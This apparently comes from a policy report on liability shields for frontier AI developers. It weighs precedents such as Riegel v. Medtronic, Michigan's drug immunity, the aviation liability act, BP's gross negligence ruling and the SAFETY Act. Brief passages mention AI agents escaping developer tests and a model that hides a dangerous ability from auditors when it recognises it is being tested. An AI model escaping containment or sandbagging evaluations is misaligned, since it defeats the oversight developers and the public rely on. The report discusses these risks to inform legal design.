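| Medical devices, 2008 | Federal approval of the device | New approvals and doctors' treatment choices |
| Malpractice claims in Oregon | Following an approved clinical guideline (a hypothetical rule) | How past claims would have ended |
| Prescription drugs in Michigan, 1995 to 2024 | Federal approval of the drug | No known measurement of safety |
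| Data breaches in Ohio, since 2018 | A security programme based on a recognised framework | No known measurement of adoption |
| Small aircraft, since 1994 | The aircraft's age | Accidents and pilots' behavior |

### Medical devices after Riegel v. Medtronic

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. In February 2008 the Supreme Court ruled against them, eight to one, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding form of review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, such approval blocks state-law claims for strict liability, breach of implied warranty and negligence, to the extent that they impose requirements "different from, or in addition to" the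 federal ones. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's own requirements.

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) used the ruling to test whether manufacturers respond to immunity. Immunity should be worth most to companies whose products carry the most risk, so the paper compared approvals in high-risk and low-risk product categories before and after the decision. Approvals in the high-risk categories rose relative to the others, which suggests that manufacturers had been holding back products partly because of liability. Doctors also changed how they treated patients with devices, in a way consistent with legal risk shifting from manufacturers to them.

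This is the most direct evidence of how producers react to a compliance shield, but its main weakness is that it measures approvals rather than injuries. An additional high-risk device might be a life-saving heart implant that fear of lawsuits had kept off the market, or a product that its maker would have redesigned or never sold if patients could sue. Under Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model of valuable activities, the first would be a success for the shield and the second might be a failure. The comparison also assumes that approvals in the two groups would have followed similar trends without the ruling. That assumption would fail if a change in technology or FDA policy affected mainly high-risk devices.

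Most federal appeals courts that considered the question before 2008 sided with manufacturers, so some companies may have adjusted before the ruling. If so, the study probably understates the full response.

### Clinical guidelines as a safe harbor for doctors

A malpractice safe harbor would protect doctors who follow an approved clinical guideline. In *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety*, Kachalia and colleagues (2014) examined how such a rule would have affected 266 closed Oregon malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009. The rule would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1% of the claims, or about three.

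The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funded the wider Oregon project, summarizes it on a page of grant reports titled *Carilion Medical Center* after its first entry. The summary helps explain the low figure. Reviewers read the files of 907 claims and found an existing guideline that applied in 133 of them, or about 15%. In the other 85%, no guideline applied, so a doctor could not have gained protection by following one. Even where a guideline applied, many doctors who followed it had probably won without the protection, and those who ignored it would not have qualified.

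The reviewers judged that about 5% of the 907 claims would never have arisen if clinicians had followed guidelines, and that a safe harbor would have resolved 9.5% of the claims faster. They estimated savings of $4 million for 2008, before the cost of running the scheme. A second summary, AHRQ's *Improving Communication*, gives the savings as 5% of Oregon's yearly malpractice liability costs. Under some versions of the rule, some patients who had received nothing would have won money, presumably because departing from a guideline would have counted against the doctor.

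The project had no comparison group of doctors working under a real safe harbor, so the reviewers compared what happened in each claim with their own judgment of what would have happened under the rule. They also knew that the patient had suffered harm, and hindsight bias could have made some injuries look easier to prevent than they were. A more basic problem is that the method assumes doctors would have treated their patients the same way under the safe harbor. Supporters of a safe harbor expect it to change treatment, and a review of old files cannot test that.

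The project therefore also surveyed more than 2,000 healthcare providers. Among those who responded, 82% agreed that a safe harbor would increase their adherence to guidelines, and 69% agreed that it would improve patient safety as a result. These answers are encouraging but weak evidence, because the respondents were predicting their own behavior under a law that would benefit them.

There is little real experience with guideline defenses. Maine tried one for a few medical specialties in the 1990s, but doctors hardly ever invoked it. *Defensive Medicine*, a review published in 2019, found no safe harbor laws then in force that could be used to test the idea. It also cites survey evidence that doctors do not trust guidelines to protect them legally. That distrust is compatible with the Oregon survey answers, because the survey asked about a rule that would give guidelines more weight than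 they have under ordinary law, where they are only evidence of proper care.

### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

In 1995 Michigan made drug manufacturers and sellers immune from product liability if the FDA had approved the drug and its labeling complied with that approval. The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), an analysis by nonpartisan Senate staff, describes this as the strongest protection of its kind in the country. The state's supreme court called the immunity "an absolute defense to a products liability claim". A company lost the immunity if it bribed an FDA official or intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to reject or withdraw the drug. The immunity also did not cover a drug sold after the FDA had ordered it off the market.

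Supporters had argued that lawsuits discouraged research, held back newer and safer drugs and raised insurance premiums. No study seems to have measured whether the law improved any of these things, or whether it made drugs more dangerous. Such effects would be hard to measure because manufacturers sell the same pills with the same labels across the country, and only about 3% of Americans live in Michigan. A company that faced lawsuits in the other 49 states had nearly as much reason to be careful as before. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the effects of a national liability shield from the absence of any visible decline in drug safety.

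The effect on compensation is much clearer. Men across the country sued the maker of Risperdal, an antipsychotic drug, for not warning them that it could make them grow breasts. The suits led to a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but courts dismissed the Michigan plaintiffs' claims, including those of some who had sued in another state to try to avoid the immunity.

The immunity also blocked claims that had little to do with a defective product. In 2011 it barred a $20 million suit in which Michigan's attorney general accused Merck of misrepresenting the safety of the painkiller Vioxx to the state's health programme for the poor. In 2020 it barred a later attorney general's negligence and public nuisance claims against opioid distributors, as well as a county's claims over fraudulent opioid marketing. These cases suggest that a broadly worded liability shield for AI developers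 could also block suits by public enforcers.

The immunity had an exception for companies that misled the FDA, but witnesses told legislators that intentional misrepresentation was hard to prove. A federal appeals court had made the exception harder to use in 2004 by holding that victims could rely on it only if the FDA itself had found fraud, though another appeals court later disagreed. Opponents of repeal proposed replacing the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that an approved drug was safe. The legislature instead abolished the immunity, and the governor signed the repeal on 7 December 2023 (Michigan Governor's Office, *Governor Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable*, 2023).

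The repeal took effect in February 2024 and did not revive claims for harm suffered while the immunity was in force. This limit matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary drug injuries. If a legislature learns from one enormous AI disaster that granting immunity was a mistake, repeal may protect only the victims of later disasters.

### Ohio and other cybersecurity safe harbors

Ohio's data breach law comes closest to what many people want for AI, because it gives a legal defense to firms that voluntarily adopt a recognised security framework. The defense took effect on 2 November 2018, according to *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims*, by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. It covers tort claims that blame a data breach on inadequate security, but a company that followed the framework could still be sued over the same incident for breach of contract or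 violation of a statute.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that Ohio's legislative analysts expected some plaintiffs not to sue and courts to dispose of other cases more quickly. No published study appears to have tested these predictions or measured whether the law led more Ohio firms to adopt a framework.

Such a study would be difficult. Firms rarely disclose details of their security programs, and many follow the same frameworks because a customer, an insurer or a federal regulator requires it. Counting compliant firms in Ohio would overstate the law's effect by including programs that already existed. A better test would compare similar firms in Ohio and neighboring states before and after 2018. Later laws allow more comparisons. Utah adopted an affirmative defense in 2021, and *Reducing Your Exposure*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a Nebraska law that has limited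 class actions over cybersecurity events since September 2025. If firms respond to these incentives, adoption should rise more where the protection is more valuable.

The closest measured example involves a much smaller reward than a limit on liability. Many states require organisations to notify people whose data they lose, but some exempt encrypted data. The exemption gives hospitals an additional reason to buy encryption software, though it removes only the duty to notify and does not change tort liability. Hospitals with valuable data may be more likely both to encrypt it and to lose it, which would make encryption look less effective than it is. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, addressed this problem by using the state exemptions, which affect the decision to encrypt but should not directly affect whether a hospital loses data.

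Miller and Tucker found no fall in publicised data losses among hospitals that used encryption, and found more losses from internal fraud and missing equipment. Encryption does little to stop an employee who is authorised to read the data, and staff may become careless if they think the software has solved the problem. The study's main weakness is that it counts losses, not the harm they caused, so encryption may still have made many lost files useless to thieves. But the result is a reason to be cautious about rewarding firms for a single visible safeguard, even one that works well against the threat it was designed for.

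According to Quinn Emanuel, Ohio gives companies up to one year to comply with a revised framework. During that year the company can rely on the old version, even if the revision responded to a newly discovered kind of attack. A year may be reasonable for a business that has to replace office systems, but a frontier AI developer might release several models in that time.

### Small aircraft and the behavior of pilots

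The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft and their original parts once they were 18 years old. Manufacturers did not have to meet any safety standard to qualify. Congress passed the act in response to a collapse in the industry. Aircraft last for decades, so manufacturers could face lawsuits over any plane they had ever built.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied what aircraft owners and pilots did when they lost the right to sue. In theory, people take less care if they expect compensation for an accident. This is usually hard to test because a change in liability also affects the manufacturer. Here the manufacturer had designed and built the plane 18 years earlier and could do little to change it, so any sudden change in safety probably came from the owners and pilots.

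In a 2008 working paper, Helland and Tabarrok combined federal registration and accident records for 1982 to 2003 and drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from more than 210,000. They compared aircraft over and under 18 years old, before and after the act, controlling for age, model, year of manufacture and general trends. The yearly probability of an accident fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. In a second test, limited to aircraft that turned 18 after 1994, they again found a fall of about 11%. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the act in 1987, the effect disappeared, as expected. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives the published estimate as 13.6%.

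Owners retired old planes sooner, and the share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%. Pilots flew much less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. Part of the fall in accidents therefore came from less flying, which is itself a loss. The data on hours flown were too coarse to separate the effect of less flying cleanly from that of greater care.

Tabarrok calls the act a win for both safety and the industry. That may be right for the period he studied, but the study cannot show whether manufacturers became less careful. The act might have encouraged them to worry less about parts that fail after 18 years. The data end in 2003, and the first planes designed under the new rule would not reach that age until the 2010s.

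The earlier growth of liability may also have made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they attribute a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to this increase. Pilots kept flying older planes, which Nelson and Drews estimate raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000, and some bought homebuilt planes with worse safety records. They used data on the whole industry and on individual models. The weakest part of their argument is that liability caused the fall in sales, because the early 1980s also brought a recession and very high interest rates, which would have reduced sales anyway. Still, this is some of the better evidence that liability can drive useful products off the market, and in this case those products were safer than the ones people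 used instead.

### What carries over to frontier AI

None of these studies measured whether producers that gained protection from liability took less care with products they still controlled. The device study comes closest, since it shows that companies changed what they brought to market. This is evidence against the claim that sophisticated companies ignore liability, at least when lawsuits are frequent enough to appear in their budgets. It doesn't show whether an AI developer's managers would respond to a disaster that has perhaps a 0.2% chance of happening in a given year.

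The aircraft result depends on who lost the right to sue. Pilots could make their own flights safer, and many did. The 1994 act does not apply to anyone who was outside the aircraft when it crashed, so people under the flight path, who had no such control, kept their claims. This exception fits AI catastrophes better than the general rule does. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts is somewhat like a pilot, and limiting its claims against the developer might make it supervise the agent more carefully. The owners of the equipment in the $10 billion cyberattack could improve their own defenses too, but they never chose to use the model and may not know what it can do, and the victims of an engineered pandemic could do even less to protect themselves.

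A manufacturer also has less control over an old plane than a developer has over an AI model on its own servers. A liability shield for an aircraft built in 1970 came too late to affect the design, but a shield for a hosted model could weaken the developer's reasons to keep improving the safeguards. Open-weight models are closer to aircraft in this respect, because the developer cannot recall them.

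The effect Nelson and Drews found may even be reversed for catastrophic AI risk. If liability delays new aircraft, people fly older, less reliable ones. If it delays a new AI model, people use an older model that may make more everyday mistakes but is usually less able to help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Delay could still lead to more deaths if the new model were much better at finding security flaws or treating disease.

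Riegel and Michigan's law both relied on an expert agency that examined each product before it could be sold. The Supreme Court noted in Riegel that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each premarket application for a device. Even so, the FDA approved the drug Vioxx, which increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. According to testimony in Michigan, FDA officials had for decades regarded lawsuits as a second layer of protection that could reveal dangers the agency's review had missed. None of the three state frontier AI laws requires an agency to approve a model before release, and SB 3444 wouldn't have either. Riegel is therefore a reasonable precedent only for a liability shield that follows a competent agency's approval of a particular model, and we still don't know whether the ruling made patients safer.

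The Oregon project suggests that immature standards may also cover few of the failures that lead to claims. Medicine has produced guidelines for decades, yet a guideline applied to only about 15% of the claims. An AI shield that covered only failures addressed by a specific requirement might apply just as rarely and give developers little reason to join. A shield that covered every failure by a certified developer would be more attractive, but it would bring back the problem of known risks that the standard misses.

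Supporters can fairly reply that AI developers have more at stake, because Oregon doctors have insurance and Ohio's defense covers only part of a typical data breach suit. A shield that could save a developer $10 billion might change behavior even if these smaller rewards did not. But nobody has shown that the smaller rewards lead firms to adopt standards, so the claim that developers would accept demanding rules in exchange for a shield is still a prediction.

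The rarity of AI disasters would also limit what a trial of an AI shield could show. Helland and Tabarrok could detect a change of 11% because small aircraft crash often, with 1,778 accidents in their data for 1993 alone. In the earlier example of six AI developers, a shield raises the combined chance of a disaster from 1.2% to 1.8% a year. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 21% without the shield and 30% with it. Since there would most likely be no disaster under either rule, a legislature could easily conclude that its shield was harmless when it had increased the annual risk by half.

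Researchers would instead have to study more frequent events, such as agents escaping from tests, along with spending on safeguards and the results of outside audits. The incident reports that state laws now require could help, but a liability shield might lead developers to disclose more incidents because they would have less fear of lawsuits. If reports rose after a legislature enacted a shield, the danger might have increased, or developers might only have become more open. Auditors would need access to developers' internal logs to tell which.

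## Excluding gross negligence and catastrophes, and weaker forms of shield

A legislature that is wary of a full shield can exclude the worst cases from protection, or give every compliant developer something less than immunity. Most of the AI proposals do at least one of these. But an exclusion helps victims only if they can prove that it applies, and some exclusions do not cover the most important cases.

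### Carelessness that falls short of gross negligence

In the six-developer example, the high-hazard developer complies with the standard by choosing care level 1. Level 2 would cost it another $20 million and prevent $60 million of expected harm. Staying at level 1 is careless, because the extra care is worth three times its cost. But the developer has met a recognised standard and its competitors do no more, so a jury would probably not call its conduct an extreme departure from reasonable care. A shield that excludes only gross negligence would then still protect it. The developer would have almost no financial reason to improve, and the exclusion would recover little of the $40 million that the full shield costs society.

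The exclusion is more useful when the missing precaution is very cheap. Monitoring accounts before the $10 billion cyberattack would have cost $2 million a year and prevented $20 million of expected harm. A court might call the failure to monitor gross negligence, especially if several competitors monitored accounts. But the developer would answer that the experts who wrote the standard did not think monitoring was necessary.

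### How a court found BP grossly negligent

In April 2010 an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and millions of barrels of oil escaped. In September 2014 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The ruling shows in unusual detail how a court applies these terms to a large company after a catastrophe.

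BP argued that gross negligence requires actual awareness of the risk as well as an extreme departure from ordinary care. Judge Carl Barbier noted that courts define the term in many ways and adopted the government's definition, which requires only the extreme departure. Because the appeals court's view was unclear, he also considered whether BP had been reckless and found that it had.

The main evidence concerned a safety test. Before the crew replaced the heavy drilling mud in the well with seawater, it had to run a pressure test to check that the cement was holding back the oil and gas. The readings conflicted, which counted as a failure, but BP's supervisor on the rig, Don Vidrine, declared the test a success. About an hour later Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, told him in effect that the test could not have succeeded with those readings. When their call ended, they had about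 36 minutes to stop the work before oil and gas rose past the well's blowout preventer. Vidrine instead ordered the crew to resume removing the mud. Hafle could have checked the well's live data on his computer and called for a halt, but he didn't.

Barbier held that both men had been reckless, because repeating the test was a very light burden compared with the danger and both knew the well had already caused trouble. He also cited Justice Joseph Story's 1822 example that leaving a bag of apples unguarded in a street for a short time is ordinary neglect, but doing the same with a bag of jewels is gross negligence. By the same reasoning, skipping a test might be ordinary negligence with a weak AI model and gross negligence with one that can attack a power grid. An exclusion for gross negligence therefore covers somewhat more conduct as the potential harm grows, even if it doesn't mention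 catastrophes.

The judge also found, as a separate ground, that a series of merely negligent acts together amounted to gross negligence. He listed eight, and observed that profit had driven three of the decisions. In January 2015, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana restated the main finding after refusing BP's request to change it or hold a new trial.

The finding raised the maximum civil penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 for each barrel spilled. The Center for Effective Government's *BP "Grossly Negligent" in 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* put the possible total at roughly $18 billion. At the lower rate, the same number of barrels would have cost BP at most about $4.6 billion. (BP later settled the penalty claim for $5.5 billion.)

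### Whether ignoring an internal warning would qualify

An AI developer might lose its shield for ignoring a warning as specific as Hafle's. Suppose a developer's rules forbid releasing a model if expert testers can get working attack code from it. The testers succeed, an engineer tells the executive in charge, and the executive releases the model anyway. These facts are close to BP's because the model failed a pass-or-fail test, the danger was obvious, and a delay would have cost little.

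Many warnings will be vaguer than that. A researcher might write that the company's monitors could miss some attacks and ask for a larger team. Colleagues might disagree, and nobody might be able to estimate the risk. Ignoring that memo could be negligent, but victims would struggle to prove that it was reckless. A good standard could help them by defining in advance which test results count as failures. Current standards mostly let the developer decide, so it can avoid failing by choosing a lenient threshold.

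A statute should also define recklessness. Under the definition Barbier used, people are reckless if they know of a high risk and disregard it, or if they know the facts that reveal the risk but fail to appreciate how serious it is when a reasonable person would have. SB 3444 would exclude reckless harm without defining the word. If a court counted only conscious disregard as reckless, a developer that sincerely misread alarming test results would keep its protection.

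Victims could also combine smaller failings, as the judge did with BP. A shortened test, an unanswered complaint from an auditor and a missing monitor might together amount to gross negligence. Victims would need the developer's internal records to find these failings, so the exclusion would help them little if a judge could dismiss the suit before the parties exchange evidence. Litigation would also take time; the ruling against BP came more than four years after the spill.

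### Whose fault counts as the company's

A company acts through its staff, so a law must specify whose recklessness counts as the company's. BP argued that it should not face the higher penalties unless the company itself had authorised or approved its employees' conduct. Barbier rejected this because Congress had removed a similar requirement from the Clean Water Act, which set the penalties.

BP was more successful on punitive damages. The judge thought the conduct was bad enough to justify them, but binding precedent required the recklessness to come from company policy or a policymaking official. Vidrine and Hafle did not make policy, so BP owed no punitive damages. The judge found that BP would have been liable for them under the rules of two other federal appeals courts. He disliked the result, remarking that oil under pressure presumably behaves the same whether an executive or a lower-level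 employee misreads the test.

SB 3444 would remove the shield if "the developer" caused the harm recklessly, but it does not specify whose state of mind counts. If a court required a reckless executive, a developer might keep its shield whenever a team leader made the bad decision. A newer problem is that an AI company's automated monitor might flag a danger in a report that no human reads. Nobody would have consciously disregarded the risk, so victims would have to argue that ignoring the company's own alarms was itself an extreme departure from reasonable care.

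### The Oil Pollution Act's cap

Congress dealt with several of these problems in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act makes companies strictly liable for oil spills but caps what they owe. Under the U.S. Code, the cap for an offshore facility is the full cost of removing the oil plus $75 million, and the President must adjust the limits for inflation. A company loses the cap if one of these caused the spill:

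- gross negligence or wilful misconduct
- a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation

The company also loses the cap if it fails to report a spill it knows or has reason to know about, or refuses to cooperate with the clean-up. The act expressly counts the conduct of employees and most contractors as the company's own.

This arrangement is much better for victims than SB 3444. They can recover up to the cap without proving that anyone was careless, and they can remove the cap by proving either gross negligence or a violation that caused the spill. In the $10 billion case, the equipment owners would recover something under a similar law even if the developer had met every requirement.

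BP had waived the cap, so these exclusions did not affect what it owed. But Barbier used the case to correct his earlier ruling on safety violations. A federal regulation required drillers to cement their wells in a way that would "prevent the direct or indirect release of fluids" into the sea. In 2012 he had ruled that a breach could not lift the cap, because he thought the regulation amounted to a ban on oil spills. After learning at trial how important cementing is, he held that a breach could lift the cap and that the failed cement had been one of the causes of the disaster.

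His first worry is still relevant to AI. If a rule required developers to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks, every such attack would violate it, so a shield that depended on compliance would disappear whenever a developer needed it. A rule requiring developers to publish a safety plan has the opposite problem, because failing to publish one will seldom cause a disaster. An exclusion for violations works best with requirements between these extremes, such as a duty to investigate accounts that repeatedly ask for attack code.

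The Oil Pollution Act also requires a causal link between the violation and the spill. Without a similar requirement, a developer that filed a form late could face $10 billion in damages for an attack it did nothing to cause. But the requirement would make victims prove what would have happened if the developer had obeyed the rule, which is already one of the hardest parts of their case. As a compromise, a legislature could presume that a serious violation contributed to the harm unless the developer proves otherwise.

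The exclusion for failing to report would be easy to copy and has few drawbacks. A developer that expects to go bankrupt has little reason to limit the damage once an accident has begun, as De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci pointed out. If prompt reporting and cooperation preserved its liability cap, the developer would have a reason to raise the alarm while other companies could still protect themselves.

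### Protection that depends on the size of the harm

The next table shows what a negligent developer would owe, in millions of dollars, under two safe harbors. One of Ball's options ends at $500 million of damage, while SB 3444's safe harbor starts at $1 billion. The last column shows a variation on Ball's idea, in which the developer owes only the damage above $500 million. The table ignores the proposals' other conditions and assumes that the developer can pay in full.

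| Total damage | No shield | SB 3444's threshold | Ball's threshold, with no protection above it | Liability only for the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 100 |
| 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 400 |
| 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 9,500 |

SB 3444's threshold could penalise a developer for limiting the damage from an accident. Suppose a developer faces a 0.5% yearly chance of an accident costing $1.6 billion, and an emergency shutdown system costing $1 million a year would halve the damage. The system would prevent $4 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth installing. Without a shield, it would also reduce the developer's expected liability by $4 million a year. Under SB 3444, the developer would owe nothing for a $1.6 billion accident but $800 million for the smaller one. Installing the system would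 therefore increase its expected liability by $4 million a year, on top of the system's $1 million price. The shield does not cover intentional or reckless harm, so a developer that deliberately let an accident grow would lose it, but declining to buy an optional system would rarely count as intentional or reckless.

Ball's threshold gives a developer good reason to keep an accident small, but no reason to prevent accidents that would stay below $500 million. It also makes liability jump at the threshold, where an extra dollar of damage could cost the developer $500 million. A developer near that point might spend far too much to stay below it, or try to conceal losses. Making the developer liable only for damage above the threshold removes the jump, and in the $10 billion case it would cost victims just 5% of their damages.

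Developers choose their safeguards before they know how large an accident will be. If accidents vary widely in size, the two thresholds have very different effects on that choice. Suppose that an accident has a 90% chance of costing $100 million and a 10% chance of costing $10 billion. The average cost is $1,090 million, of which $90 million comes from the smaller accidents and $1,000 million from the larger ones. Under SB 3444's threshold, a negligent developer would be liable after nine accidents in ten, but for only about 8% of the average cost. Under Ball's threshold, it would be liable after one accident in ten, but for about 92% of the average cost. Ball's version would free developers from most lawsuits and still preserve most of the deterrence. If the developer had only $4 billion, its average liability under Ball's version would fall to $400 million, still more than four times the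 amount under SB 3444.

The neutral party that Ball has in mind would also have to measure the damage, which would be hard in the first months after a disaster. Deaths from an engineered disease could continue for years, and owners may not know for months whether damaged equipment can be repaired. A court might dismiss early suits because the damage appeared to be $450 million, and then learn that it was $550 million. The law would need a way to reopen those suits. If the developer owed nothing below $500 million and the full amount above it, that $100 million error could change its liability by $550 million. If the developer owed only the excess over $500 million, the same error would change its liability by $50 million.

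The parties will also dispute which losses to count together. If criminals used the same flaw in a model to rob a thousand businesses of $1 million each over six months, the developer would want to count a thousand small incidents under Ball's threshold but one large incident under that of Illinois's SB 3444. The bill leaves room for this dispute because its definition of critical harm does not limit the deaths or damage to a single incident or period. A developer could argue that several separate autonomous crimes by one model should count together, and that it no longer owes damages it would otherwise owe once the total reaches $1 billion. A court might well reject that reading, but California's SB 53 avoids the dispute by referring to a single incident.

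### Harm by a developer's own systems

Ball's exclusion for a developer's own escaped systems, which SB 3444 lacks, is easy to defend. If a customer commits a crime with a model, the victims can in theory sue the customer. But when an agent breaks out of a developer's test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the developer is usually the only party that could have contained it and the only one worth suing. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the European debate over responsibility for harm, including harm during testing and before release.

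Theft of a model's weights is a harder case, because Ball's paper describes the protected harm in some places as customer or user misuse and in others as "misuse by others". A thief who uses stolen weights in an attack is not a customer, so the narrower wording would leave the developer liable for poor security, while the broader wording might protect the developer. The narrower wording is better because securing the weights is up to the developer, not its customers.

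Excluding one kind of harm from the shield also affects how a developer spends its safety budget. Suppose it has $10 million to spend on one of two measures. Better detection of criminal customers would prevent $60 million of expected harm, and stronger containment during tests would prevent $30 million. If the shield covers misuse but not escapes, detection saves the developer nothing in damages, so it chooses containment even though detection would prevent twice as much harm. The certifier would have to correct this by requiring better detection.

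The law should require the developer to prove that a human directed the harm, since the developer holds the records of what its system did. Otherwise victims could lose their cases because they cannot tell whether an agent was following a criminal's instructions or had gone far beyond them.

### False statements to certifiers

A developer that lies to obtain a certificate should lose the liability shield that depends on it. Ball's plan withdraws protection from deceitful developers. SB 3444 is weaker on this point. It requires a developer that relies on an agreement with a federal agency to file a certification with the state attorney general. A materially false statement in that certification would violate the act, but the bill doesn't provide that the developer would lose its shield.

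An exclusion limited to deliberate lies would also be too narrow, because a developer might accurately describe its safeguards to an auditor in January and weaken them in March, making that description false. A rule like the 30-day updating deadline in the RISE Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate, could require developers to tell the certifier about important changes and newly discovered dangers.

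The most difficult case is one in which a model recognises that it is being tested and hides a dangerous ability from the auditor without the developer's knowledge. The developer has not lied, so an exclusion for fraud would leave it protected even though its certificate is based on a false result. A legislature could instead make the shield depend on the test results being substantially correct. Developers would object that this makes them responsible for something they could not have known, but they are still better placed than victims to improve the tests.

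### The SAFETY Act and approved anti-terrorism products

The SAFETY Act of 2002 has far narrower exclusions than the Oil Pollution Act. Congress passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to encourage companies to sell products and services that prevent terrorism or limit its effects. It offers two levels of protection against lawsuits that follow an act of terrorism:

| | Designation | Certification |
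|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The product works, in tests or in earlier use | The product also performs as intended and is safe, after a full government review of its design |
| What it receives | A limit on liability, matched by compulsory insurance, and no punitive damages | A presumption that a complete defense applies |

According to the U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Designations* page, the department sets the maximum liability for each product. The U.S. Code also reduces victims' awards by any amount they are entitled to receive from other sources, such as their own insurance.

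The certification creates a nominally rebuttable presumption. Victims can overcome it only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct when it submitted information for the government's review. Gross negligence in making the product is not enough, and apparently neither is concealing a defect that the seller discovered after the review. A developer with this kind of presumption would be almost as safe from lawsuits as one with full immunity.

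The act's conditions for granting protection are stricter than its exclusions. The criteria for designating a product include how much liability the seller might face, the danger to the public without the product, and whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the product would stay off the market without protection. None of the AI proposals would require a developer to show that it needs protection. Companies have kept releasing frontier models without it, so few developers would pass such a test. An AI tool built to detect intrusions would be a better candidate than a general-purpose model, because its main effect is to reduce the danger that the shield covers.

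Another weakness in the act is that it is unclear whether judges can decide that an attack was an act of terrorism when the department's secretary has not. The issue arose after October 2017, when a gunman fired on a concert crowd from his room in an MGM hotel in Las Vegas. CSC, the security contractor, had received a SAFETY Act certification less than six months earlier. MGM relied on that certification and sued hundreds of the victims, asking federal courts to declare it immune, as JD Supra describes. Claims Journal (2018) reported the department's reply that its secretary had the authority to decide whether an attack was an act of terrorism and had made no such decision about this one. A lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* said that the statute was not designed for judges to decide instead. MGM eventually agreed to a settlement worth up to $800 million,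 which left the question open.

An AI shield could cause a similar dispute if it depended on whether a model had acted without meaningful human intervention. The statute should specify who decides this and by when. It should also specify who can rely on a certificate, since a business that deploys a certified model might claim the developer's protection, as MGM claimed its contractor's.

### What a rebuttable presumption does to incentives

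The effect of a rebuttable presumption depends on how often victims would still win against a developer that was in fact careless. Let q be that chance for the high-hazard developer at level 1, and let A be its assets, up to the cost of the disaster. To begin with, assume that a developer at level 2 has taken reasonable care and never loses. Staying at level 1 saves $20 million in care and exposes the developer to expected damages of q × 0.8% × A. It therefore moves to level 2 only if

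q × 0.008 × A > $20 million

| Cost of the disaster | Developer's assets | Expected damages at level 1 if victims always win | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $2.5 billion or less | $20 million or less | No value is enough |
| $10 billion | $4 billion | $32 million | 62.5% |
| $10 billion | $10 billion or more | $80 million | 25% |
| $1 trillion | $131 billion | $1,048 million | 1.9% |

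A presumption that victims can overcome half the time would thus remove the incentive for the developer with $4 billion but preserve it for one with $10 billion. For a disaster costing $1 trillion, a developer as rich as Anthropic would take the extra care even if victims won only one case in fifty. The same formula applies to an exclusion for gross negligence, with q as the chance that a court finds the developer grossly negligent. If that chance is 5%, the exclusion preserves the incentive in the $1 trillion case but not in the $10 billion cases. This result depends on the precaution being cheap and on managers responding to remote risks, which is uncertain.

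q depends largely on how the presumption is drafted. If the presumption disappears once victims produce some contrary evidence, q will be close to what it is in an ordinary negligence suit. Requiring "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter test than civil courts normally apply, would lower it. A rule like Texas's would lower it further for a developer that was honest with regulators and followed an adequate standard, and the SAFETY Act's version would bring it close to zero.

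A presumption can also help by protecting careful developers from mistaken verdicts. Suppose that without one, victims win 70% of cases against a careless developer and 20% against a careful one, and that a presumption cuts these figures to 40% and 5%. A careful high-hazard developer with $10 billion in assets would then expect to pay $1 million in damages instead of $4 million. It would still choose level 2, which would cost it $31 million in total, compared with $42 million for level 1. If it had $4 billion in assets, it would narrowly prefer level 2 without the presumption but would choose level 1 with it.

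The presumption might also persuade developers to join a voluntary scheme. In the six-developer example, with strict liability outside the scheme, a full shield attracted everyone but left the total cost to society at $240 million. Suppose the scheme instead offers a weak presumption of reasonable care, which victims overcome 70% of the time against a careless member and 20% of the time against a careful one. The figures below are each developer's own costs in millions of dollars, with assets of $4 billion:

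| | Best choice outside the scheme | Level 1 inside | Level 2 inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-hazard developer | 16 | **11.6** | At least 30 |
| High-hazard developer | 38 | 32.4 | **31.6** |

All six join, and the high-hazard developer chooses level 2. The total cost to society is $200 million, the lowest attainable. In this example, a weak presumption does everything the full shield did and also keeps the high-hazard developer careful. The margin is thin, though, because if victims overcame the presumption in fewer than 67.5% of cases against a careless member, the high-hazard developer would stop at level 1 and the total would return to $240 million. That would be no worse than the full shield, and victims would still have some chance of compensation.

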